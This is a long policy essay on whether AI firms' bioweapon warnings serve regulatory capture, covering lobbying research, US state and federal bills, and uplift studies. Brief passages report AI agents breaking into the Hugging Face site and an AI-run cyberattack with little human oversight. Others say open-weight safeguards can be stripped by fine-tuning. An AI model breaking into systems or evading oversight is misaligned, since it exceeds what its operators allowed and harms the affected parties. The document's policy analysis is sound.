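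The design of a law also affects the risk of capture. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares fixed rules with a system of safety cases, in which the developer must argue in a structured document that its model is safe enough and the regulator judges the argument. Developers usually know more than officials, so it is efficient to have them work out how to show that a model is safe. But a regulator that no longer has to decide what good safety practice looks like may rely more on the industry and build up less expertise of its own.

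Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in the written comments that anyone may send to a US agency, where researchers can observe it directly. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal consultations and proposals about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture.

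Tran and colleagues did find that when businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The finding is exploratory, and preprints are normal in AI. More importantly for biology, comments are probably the wrong place to look, since the developers have given their warnings in testimony, product documents and private briefings. The paper acknowledges that industry has large advantages in the media, in lobbying and in congressional testimony.

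### The accusations and the replies

In autumn 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann reports the accusation in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun feared that a few companies would control AI, and he wanted AI systems to be open source. Tangermann mentions a pandemic among the scares that LeCun rejected, but the word is Tangermann's, and LeCun's quoted remarks are about AI doom in general.

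LeCun returned to the subject in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Of all the accusations, this one comes closest to showing regulatory capture at work, because a company's warning promptly led a senator to call for regulation. But a senator's post is far from a law, and the warning was about hacking rather than bioweapons.

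In an October 2025 post reported by Pietsch, David Sacks replied to the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Biological weapons are among the catastrophic risks the law covers, but Sacks's post wasn't about them. That May, he had complained that biological warnings were grabs for headlines. Critics often quote these three accusations in arguments about bioweapons, but none of them was aimed at a particular biological warning.

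Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state law only because Congress was slow. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was using its size against smaller firms, but it doesn't address the former staffer's point about companies that want the law to codify what they already do. Anthropic was publishing its safety policy and test results before SB 53, so the transparency law required little new of it.

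However, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill in public. OpenAI said it could "live with" the bill, but only after it had passed. If SB 53 reliably protected large incumbents, the others should have wanted it too.

Amodei published a longer reply on 21 October. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as a rebuttal of "inaccurate claims" in which Amodei stressed that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should encourage beneficial uses, such as medicine, and limit harmful ones. Amodei also argued that it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage start-ups, because they are among its most important customers. That is true of start-ups that build products on Claude, but less true of those that offer a cheaper alternative to it, which are the ones an accusation of capture is about.

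Most people in this argument had a stake in it, though that does not make the accusations of capture wrong. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, said his venture capital firm had invested in it. On the other side, Sacks is a venture capitalist, LeCun's employer released open-weight models, and Andreessen's firm owns a large portfolio of AI companies. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that Andreessen was spending millions on his own political agenda and that Meta had about thirty lobbyists. A post on the forum LessWrong calls the tactic of alleging capture to defeat a regulation *reverse regulatory capture*. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations that serve the accuser's business, citing statements by Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

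### Research on how AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers gave them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts in 15 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academics in 10.

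Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at that point. Most worried that industry would get weak rules or none, the opposite of what LeCun and Sacks feared. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two were sceptical. One sceptic, a think-tank executive, reasoned that companies had no use for a barrier against competitors until they had a commercially successful product. That reason no longer applies now that Anthropic's products sell well.

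The interview sample was small and not random, and the study records what experts believed about lobbying that mostly happens in private. Still, the researchers noted that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. If that is true of the companies that warn about bioweapons, their public calls for regulation look more like advertising than a plan to be regulated. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* similarly complains that although the US government had let industry expertise lead its approach to AI oversight, much of the industry then fought SB 1047, a narrow Californian safety bill, as hard as it could.

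Yew and Judge argue that companies use safety practices to avoid regulation, which they call "anti-regulatory AI". Their central example is testing for dangerous capabilities, together with "if-then" commitments such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds. They say companies describe the tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary policies look sufficient, but also as a young science, which makes binding law look premature. Amodei made the second argument about SB 1047 in 2024, when he wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

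A company could sincerely hold both views, since a test can be the best available and still be too unsettled to write into law. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety measures fail or that the companies are lying, but they suggest that the policies may change little in practice. They quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its policy would not alter current uses of Claude. That quotation is now weaker evidence, at least for biology, because Anthropic blocks many biological requests and restricts its strongest model to vetted partners. Their argument about regulation can still hold, because a company that restricts its own product may find it easier to persuade a legislature that no law is needed.

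Yew and Judge apply the same analysis to the companies' critics. Talk of openness, like talk of danger, can win favourable rules. Google asked the European Union to keep open-source software outside its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. Because the definitions are vague, a company can then benefit by getting people to call its model open source, as Meta did with its Llama models despite objections.

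Warnings may also affect which harms officials think about. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports a keyword search of the technical documents of seven leading model families from 2022 to 2025. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had received more attention in the last two years, while addiction and the loss of users' skills got very little. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations, including that a company has little incentive to discourage heavy use of its product. Warning about a weapon that almost no customer wants to build puts less revenue at risk. But they studied company documents and research papers, so they can't show that legislators neglected addiction because they were focused on pathogens.

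Other academic work is broader and proves less about biology. Dickinson cites Metcalf (2025), who argues that rapid innovation, concentration and the companies' superior information make AI especially prone to capture. These are reasons to expect capture, but an accuser would still have to find a case of it. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for cases in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Their summary, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reports 249 instances that fit one of 27 patterns of corporate influence. The count shows that journalists often describe such conduct, but it doesn't establish that each instance left the public with a worse rule.

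### What would have to be observed

Under the strict definition, the charge that companies use biological warnings to capture regulation would need all of the following:

1. A government adopts a specific rule that favours the companies giving the warnings. A proposal or a failed bill could show an attempt at capture, but a senator's alarmed post shows neither.
2. The people who wrote the rule relied on the companies' warnings. Hearing transcripts, successive drafts and an agency's published reasons could establish this. If the authors relied on government tests or independent trials instead, the companies' warnings probably didn't cause the rule.
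3. The companies gain more from the rule than they pay for it, after counting exemptions and the cost to rivals of their own size. An open-weight developer's costs have to include any duty that it cannot meet at any price.
4. The public loses compared with some realistic alternative. This requires an estimate of how much uplift the models give and how far the rule reduces it, set against the research and competition that the rule prevents.
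5. The companies sought the harmful feature. The most telling evidence would be a choice between two drafts that protected the public equally well, in which a company lobbied for the one that did more damage to its competitors. Opposing an exemption for small firms would also count, and supporting one counts the other way. Internal emails about competitors would be better evidence of intent than any public statement.

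Proving Yew and Judge's version of the charge starts with different evidence. A critic would have to show that a government abandoned or weakened a binding rule because officials accepted the companies' voluntary thresholds instead, and that the public was less safe as a result. A critic can believe that some companies want strict rules for their rivals and others want no rules, but can't use one company's warning as proof of both unless they can say which law the company was trying to get.

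## Proposed rules and their effect on open-weight models

Advocates of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry about warnings of bioweapons. Governments tolerate technologies that help people write spam or cheat in exams, but one attack with a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people, so biological risk is the strongest reason anyone gives for restricting powerful models. The obvious restrictions would make developers monitor how people use a model, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Only closed developers can do all this, so a law that required it of every developer would in practice ban open-weight models.

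*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, a 2024 commentary from the Washington think tank ITIF that warns against regulating early, reports that in 2023 some legislators wanted a central AI agency and cited biological threats as a main concern. Some experts went further and called for a total ban on open-source language models.

### One fact, two conclusions

Amodei accepts the factual part of this argument. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, he has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open weights value the same property because it means no single company controls who uses a model or how.

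*Beyond the binary*, a proposal for rules on open weights from the European think tank CFG, explains that users can bypass a published model's safeguards or remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Fine-tuning costs little, and even well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. CFG wants developers to publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

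Rules of this sort look neutral but are harder for open-weight developers to meet. Suppose a law makes every large model pass the same biological test before release, and two equally capable models fail it, one closed and one open-weight. The developer of the closed model can add classifiers that block dangerous questions, take the test again and pass. Classifiers don't help the open-weight developer, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. That developer has to remove the knowledge from the model itself, for instance by leaving virology papers out of the training text.

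*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay by an AI safety researcher, roughly estimates that such filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third. Some risk would remain because a would-be terrorist could train the model on the missing papers. A test that treats open-weight and closed models alike would therefore stop more open-weight ones. Critics can call that a barrier to competition, and Amodei can say the test is working as intended. The text of the law doesn't settle who is right, because that depends on how much uplift the models give.

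The essay also shows that someone can believe in the danger without supporting a ban. Its author estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. The author puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". A 0.1% chance would give 30,000 deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance nearer 0.3%, or an allowance for deadlier pandemics and for attackers who imitate one another. The author stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

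Even so, the author advises people whose main worry is AI escaping human control not to campaign against releasing these models. Outside researchers can study and modify open weights, and the author thinks the resulting safety work probably saves more lives than the bioweapons would take. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is still true, the benefit is much smaller, and the small models could provide most of it.

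### Licences and reports, 2023

The proposals closest to the critics' fears date from 2023. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. As ITIF notes, he wanted regulation of models "that could help create novel biological agents". He also said that the rules shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source projects, but he didn't explain how an agency could license the most capable models and exempt open ones once those became equally capable.

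Two months later, researchers including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published *Frontier AI Regulation*. It proposed safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and possibly licences for the most capable models. The dangerous abilities it cited to justify these rules included helping a non-expert design and make new biological weapons, and it described open-sourcing as one way such abilities could spread beyond anyone's control.

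Congress passed no such law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only required developers to report to the government. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to disclose their training plans, their security for the model's weights and their test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

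The lower threshold is the most explicit use of biological risk in any rule on AI from that period, but it doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. University laboratories and biotechnology firms build sequence models, which aren't chatbots, so the threshold added no costs for companies that compete with ChatGPT or Claude. The order also asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and in July 2024 the department recommended monitoring them without restricting them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

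Altman did not keep up his campaign for licences either. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be disastrous. This counts against critics who treat his 2023 testimony as OpenAI's settled plan, although a company can also lose interest in a barrier once it expects the barrier to slow it down too.

### The state bills

States legislated while Congress did not act. The table lists the bills on catastrophic risk that come up most often in the argument over regulatory capture.

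| Bill | Whom it binds | Main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (governor vetoed it in 2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Safety plan, outside audits, reasonable care to prevent mass harm, ability to shut down copies the developer controls | Judged, after amendments, that benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed it |
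| California SB 53 (2025) | Full duties only above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Supported it | Could "live with" it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, in force from January 2027) | Large developers, with a $500 million revenue test | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Supported it | Supported it |
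| Illinois SB 315 (legislature passed it in 2026) | The largest AI firms | Safety plans, incident reports, published summaries of yearly independent tests | Supported it | Supported it |
| Massachusetts, stronger version (2026) | Large developers | Independent tests every six months, public findings, lawsuits by the attorney general | Supported it | Endorsed a weaker version |

SB 1047 was the harshest of these for open-weight developers. The harms it covered included helping to make a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. An amendment limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which removed the requirement that open-weight developers couldn't have met. But a company that published its weights would still have had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions didn't cause a catastrophe, and it's hard to see how Meta, for example, could have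 done that for every version of Llama.

If AI companies' biological warnings were a plan to shut out open models, California's SB 1047 was the opportunity to do it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm approval after asking for changes that weakened it. The bill was aimed at the most expensive models, which protected small firms. Governor Gavin Newsom objected to that limit in his veto message, saying the bill would miss smaller models that might be equally dangerous.

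SB 53 covers biological weapons too, but an open-weight developer can meet all its duties by publishing documents and reporting incidents. A start-up with $20 million in revenue is exempt from the full duties. The RAISE Act is similar, because New York's governor negotiated it down from a bill that would have forbidden the release of unreasonably dangerous models. OpenAI supported the final version, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the act.

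The Illinois bill, SB 315, supports the critics' case better. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said that its requirements mirror tests that leading companies already do voluntarily, and that the law would set a "baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". This closely matches the former congressional staffer's account of large firms that want the law to codify what they already do. The press story that quotes him, reposted on SoylentNews, infers that smaller firms may find the requirements harder to meet. But the bill binds only the largest firms, so the rivals that would have to catch up are also very large. Google and Apple belong to Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill and objected to exposing "sensitive systems to untested auditors".

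OpenAI and Anthropic, which critics usually accuse together, took different positions on AI legislation in Massachusetts. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had endorsed a bill that lacked the independent tests and the attorney general's power to sue found in the version Anthropic had backed weeks earlier. In August, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was warning of confusion while lawmakers sought the strictest state safeguards in the country. By September, a Senate proposal would have required large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic and its two biggest American competitors were on opposite sides.

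The stricter bill protects the public better because only it requires an outsider to check the model. A critic could argue that Anthropic prefers this bill because the company tests its models more than its competitors do. That is possible, but a sincere company would also choose the stronger bill.

### July 2026

The dispute over open weights escalated in July 2026, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had built the model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions.

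Axios reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks and other critics said that the resulting scrutiny could become regulatory capture. OpenAI, which has an open model of its own, complained about distillation, while Anthropic focused more on misuse. OpenAI's spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly.

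On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open weights. A separate letter on behalf of 179 start-ups had made a similar request on 22 July. AI Central's *Cui Bono* says that the number of signatories to the Nvidia letter grew from 25 companies to more than 270 within two weeks. According to Masnick (2026), in *open weights* on Techdirt, OpenAI and Google signed it only after their absence had become the focus of attention. That left Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not signed.

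Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Shepard and Eastland explain in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he had declined to sign the letter because he disagreed with its claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models. Masnick responded in a headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

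AI Central points out that all of this suited Anthropic commercially, but the biological warning supports only part of it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei as saying that his "primary concern" was authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States has and using them for military superiority or repression. That concern is his reason for chip controls and, largely, for the action against distillation. Those two measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors most directly, and he could argue for both even if no model knew any biology. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are his reasons for mandatory testing, the one measure that would also apply to Claude.

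He also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". If he means it, most open models should pass a test, and a critic could hold him to that by asking which existing ones he thinks would fail.

The signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Palantir, which signed, had just announced a partnership with Nvidia to build open-weight models for government agencies. Researchers had less commercial concerns. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since outsiders can modify and study open models much more freely than closed ones.

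The China FIREWALL Act, the bill that later came closest to the critics' fears, had little to do with pathogens. House members introduced it on 1 October, and it would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It selects models by nationality, regardless of how dangerous they are.

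Strict treatment of closed models can also help open ones. In a letter published by Sen. Warner's office (2026) in August, senators told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable" handling of American models was giving customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Two months earlier, an export-control order had temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. No other rule in this history did more immediate damage to a closed developer, and a company would be very unlikely to lobby for such an order.

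### Anthropic writes its own bill

In June 2026 Amodei called for regulation modelled on the US aviation regulator, and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The spending test matters for open weights because a company that gives its models away may earn too little to meet the revenue test but still spend billions on research.

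By October Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework, and Politico obtained it. The bill would require developers to test their models and publish the findings, and independent evaluators would review them regularly. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

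The judge could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk also had to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or potentially cause over $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that other harms, such as AI-powered fraud, would never qualify. The biological threat therefore limits the government's power in this bill, because officials couldn't act on dangers outside the list, and those who suspected a biological danger would have to show that a catastrophe was close.

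The aviation comparison is also a poor match for the draft bill. An aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before an airliner carries passengers, but under the bill a company could sell a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

Much of the criticism therefore came from people who wanted tougher rules. thezvi collected many of the reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, thought the bill would protect people less against catastrophe than existing law does, partly because it would prevent states from suspending a dangerous model themselves. Another critic said it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker in some key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. He thought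 a company might sensibly want weaker emergency powers if it didn't trust the president to use them fairly. That motive is self-interested, and it is believable given the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

Sacks, by contrast, said that the draft's lower threshold for calling a system "frontier" could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report. But very few start-ups would qualify if the draft keeps the framework's tests for revenue and research spending.

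*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes at length from a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the bill's harm thresholds came straight from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He said Anthropic would make clearer what states could still regulate, and was looking at ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators. Thezvi was unimpressed, and noted that the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a site that hosts open-weight models, would not have met the thresholds.

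Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. This draft is the best evidence of what it wanted, and it contains no licensing requirement, no ban on open weights and no duty to monitor users. It would give Anthropic a single set of national rules and make it hard for the government to switch Claude off.

### Congress after the midterms

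Rep. Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill scales its duties to the size of the developer. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons and uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Those figures were almost standard by late 2026, so they are weak evidence of any one company's influence.

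Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with two stronger proposals that followed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce secretary block unacceptably dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before any advanced model is released. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

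MONITOR, which a senator has proposed, is close to what Altman asked for in 2023. An approval rule is especially hard on open-weight developers because a mistaken approval cannot be undone once the weights are released. With a closed model, the regulator can approve it provisionally and withdraw the approval if users find a way around the safeguards. A careful regulator would therefore demand more evidence from the open developer, even if the law never mentions open weights.

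Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, a duty that open-weight developers can't meet. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take over. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory that gives its weights away and earns little from them would be exempt. One that also sells a popular hosted version might be covered, and it couldn't comply, because it can switch off its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. However, the bill followed the Hugging Face breach, and concerns about biology played little part in it.

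The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency at least 30 days to examine covered models before release for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, MeriTalk reports. That would go beyond President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary access and disclaimed any licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, questions how voluntary the order's system is.

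In September, the companies' chief executives signed an accord with the president that relies mostly on voluntary measures. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

### Screening DNA orders

One rule that the AI companies have asked for would not restrict other AI companies. In June 2026 executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined scientists and national-security figures in asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Companies that sell these materials mostly decide for themselves whether to check for dangerous sequences. According to SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would require sellers to screen customers and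 orders, and to keep records for investigators.

The reasoning is that a design on a computer does no harm until somebody makes it, so the point of manufacture is a good place for a check. A check there works equally well whether the customer got help from Claude, a Chinese open-weight model or a textbook, which weakens the case for restricting open weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that much better screening, with serious checks on customers' identities, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but that it wouldn't be enough once AI can help with research on new weapons. A company that secretly wanted to outlaw open models would undermine its own aim by promoting a measure that makes them safer.

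Screening also has support outside the companies that issue the warnings. ITIF, which considered the early biological warnings alarmist, preferred to strengthen biosecurity policies that apply regardless of the technology an attacker uses, and screening is one such policy.

A suspicious reader could still see an advantage for AI companies, because the DNA suppliers would do the work and pay for it. If Congress decided that screening had solved the problem, it might see less need to regulate the models. Supporting screening for that reason would be an attempt to avoid regulation, not to shut out rivals. The appeal is also weak evidence of sincerity, since an AI company gives up almost nothing by supporting it.

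### Which rules fit the charge

The licensing proposals of 2023 best fit the charge that companies use bioweapon warnings to seek favourable regulation. People at the leading companies asked for licensing, partly on the grounds of biological weapons risk, and licensing is a well-known barrier to newcomers. Congress didn't adopt the proposals, and Altman later turned against the idea.

The disclosure laws in California and New York don't fit the claim that the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation, and the DNA rule fits it least of all. Open-weight developers can comply with the disclosure laws, and small companies are exempt from most of the duties. Any advantage these laws give Anthropic is over competitors of its own size that have been less open, which is fairly mild and arguably a public benefit. The same is true of the Illinois law, although Fernandez's remark shows that Anthropic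 knew it would cost the company little.

Anthropic's draft bill fits Yew and Judge's charge better than the opposite one made by LeCun and Sacks. The bill would give Congress a national law that looks serious about bioweapons in exchange for limiting what the states and most of the federal government can do. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. If a later draft kept the high thresholds after this much criticism, it would be more damaging evidence than the first.

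Mandatory testing before release is the hardest proposal to judge and the central issue in the dispute over open weights. Amodei has openly asked for it, giving biological weapons as one of his reasons. His critics are right that it would stop some open-weight models while letting equally capable closed ones through. But that harms the public only if the stopped models are safe enough to publish. To know whether they are, we need evidence about biology rather than lobbying.

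## Whether the warnings go further than the evidence

Both charges would be stronger if the warnings exaggerated the danger. Whether they do depends on uplift, and in 2023 critics complained that almost nobody had measured it.

1a3orn, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, made this complaint at length in the November 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to ban powerful open-weight models because of bioweapons must show two things. The first, the "Principle of Substitution", is that a model helps attackers more than the internet, textbooks and videos do. An encyclopedia explains how to make gunpowder, so stopping a chatbot from explaining it achieves nothing. The second, the "Blocker Principle", is that a lack of information is what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments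 can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. 1a3orn reasoned that if information is 0.1% of the difficulty of making a bioweapon, a model can remove only that 0.1%.

The percentages are only a loose description, because an attacker has to clear every hurdle. Suppose that one would-be attacker in a thousand could manage the laboratory work, and that half of those could find the information without a model. A model that gave all of them the information would double the number who succeed. If only one in a hundred of them could find it unaided, the same model would multiply the number by a hundred, although the laboratory work would be as hard as before. The effect of a model therefore depends on how many otherwise capable people fail for lack of knowledge that it could give them.

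### The audit of one policy paper

1a3orn applied the two principles to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation. The paper argued that some models may become too dangerous to publish and gave biological weapons as one reason. 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological risk they could find in it.

The paper sometimes claimed more than its sources did. It cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but the only such compounds 1a3orn could find in the report were already available online. Another cited work listed ways chatbots might help an attacker, but left open whether they taught any better than a search engine. 1a3orn thought the best evidence was Anthropic's blog post and Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023, but these gave only the company's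 conclusions. Nobody outside could tell whether the experts who spent 150 hours questioning the model had spent as long looking for the same answers on the internet.

That left one experiment, which several other policy documents also cited. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had small groups of students without scientific training ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and gave advice on obtaining them. No group tried the same exercise with a search engine, so the result couldn't show that the chatbots had given more help than a search engine would have.

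The experiment was still influential. According to Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the journal Science covered it, and a wave of further reports helped bring the subject to senior policymakers. Later in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. If governments heard overstated claims that year, some came from academics who were not selling chatbots.

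While 1a3orn was writing, a second experiment appeared. People with college-level to graduate-level knowledge of biology questioned Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, both in its ordinary form and without safeguards. They obtained several, but not all, of the steps towards acquiring the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had found every step in public sources, and again there was no comparison group that used only the internet. 1a3orn's broader objection was that, Anthropic's private data aside, no study in the chain of citations could have produced a result in favour of open models.

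Commenters on the essay replied that 1a3orn had attacked a claim the policy paper didn't make. The paper was about future models, and its authors wrote in a footnote that they did "not claim that existing models are already too risky". They wanted developers to assess the risks first and to hold a model back if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the distinction between existing and future models, but pointed out that the paper also called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could have dangerous abilities, and recommended policies based on that assumption. A reader could easily conclude that the evidence already existed.

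One of the people behind SecureBio's Llama 2 experiment also replied, agreeing that a search-engine control would have made the study much more rigorous and that the study did not show current open models significantly raising the risk from non-experts. But the commenter thought the essay missed why people use language models, which is that they work as cheap expert tutors. The commenter asked whether anyone confident that the models won't help with bioweapons would also bet that they will have almost no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years.

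That is a good challenge, and a supporter of open source in the same discussion partly accepted it. This person wrote that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was a losing argument in the long run, but that electric light and paper are useful for making bioweapons too, so opponents of open models ought to show that AI helps weapon-makers more than it helps everyone else.

A SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers withhold some of their evidence because publishing it might help an attacker. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret evidence has to be beyond reproach in everything it does publish, and should pay informed opponents to work with it. The same demand could be made of companies that warn about their own models.

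1a3orn was right about what the 2023 research had proved, and a co-author of one of the two experiments agreed on the main point. But a study without a control group gives no more reason to think the chatbots were useless than to think they were dangerous.

### The controlled studies of January 2024

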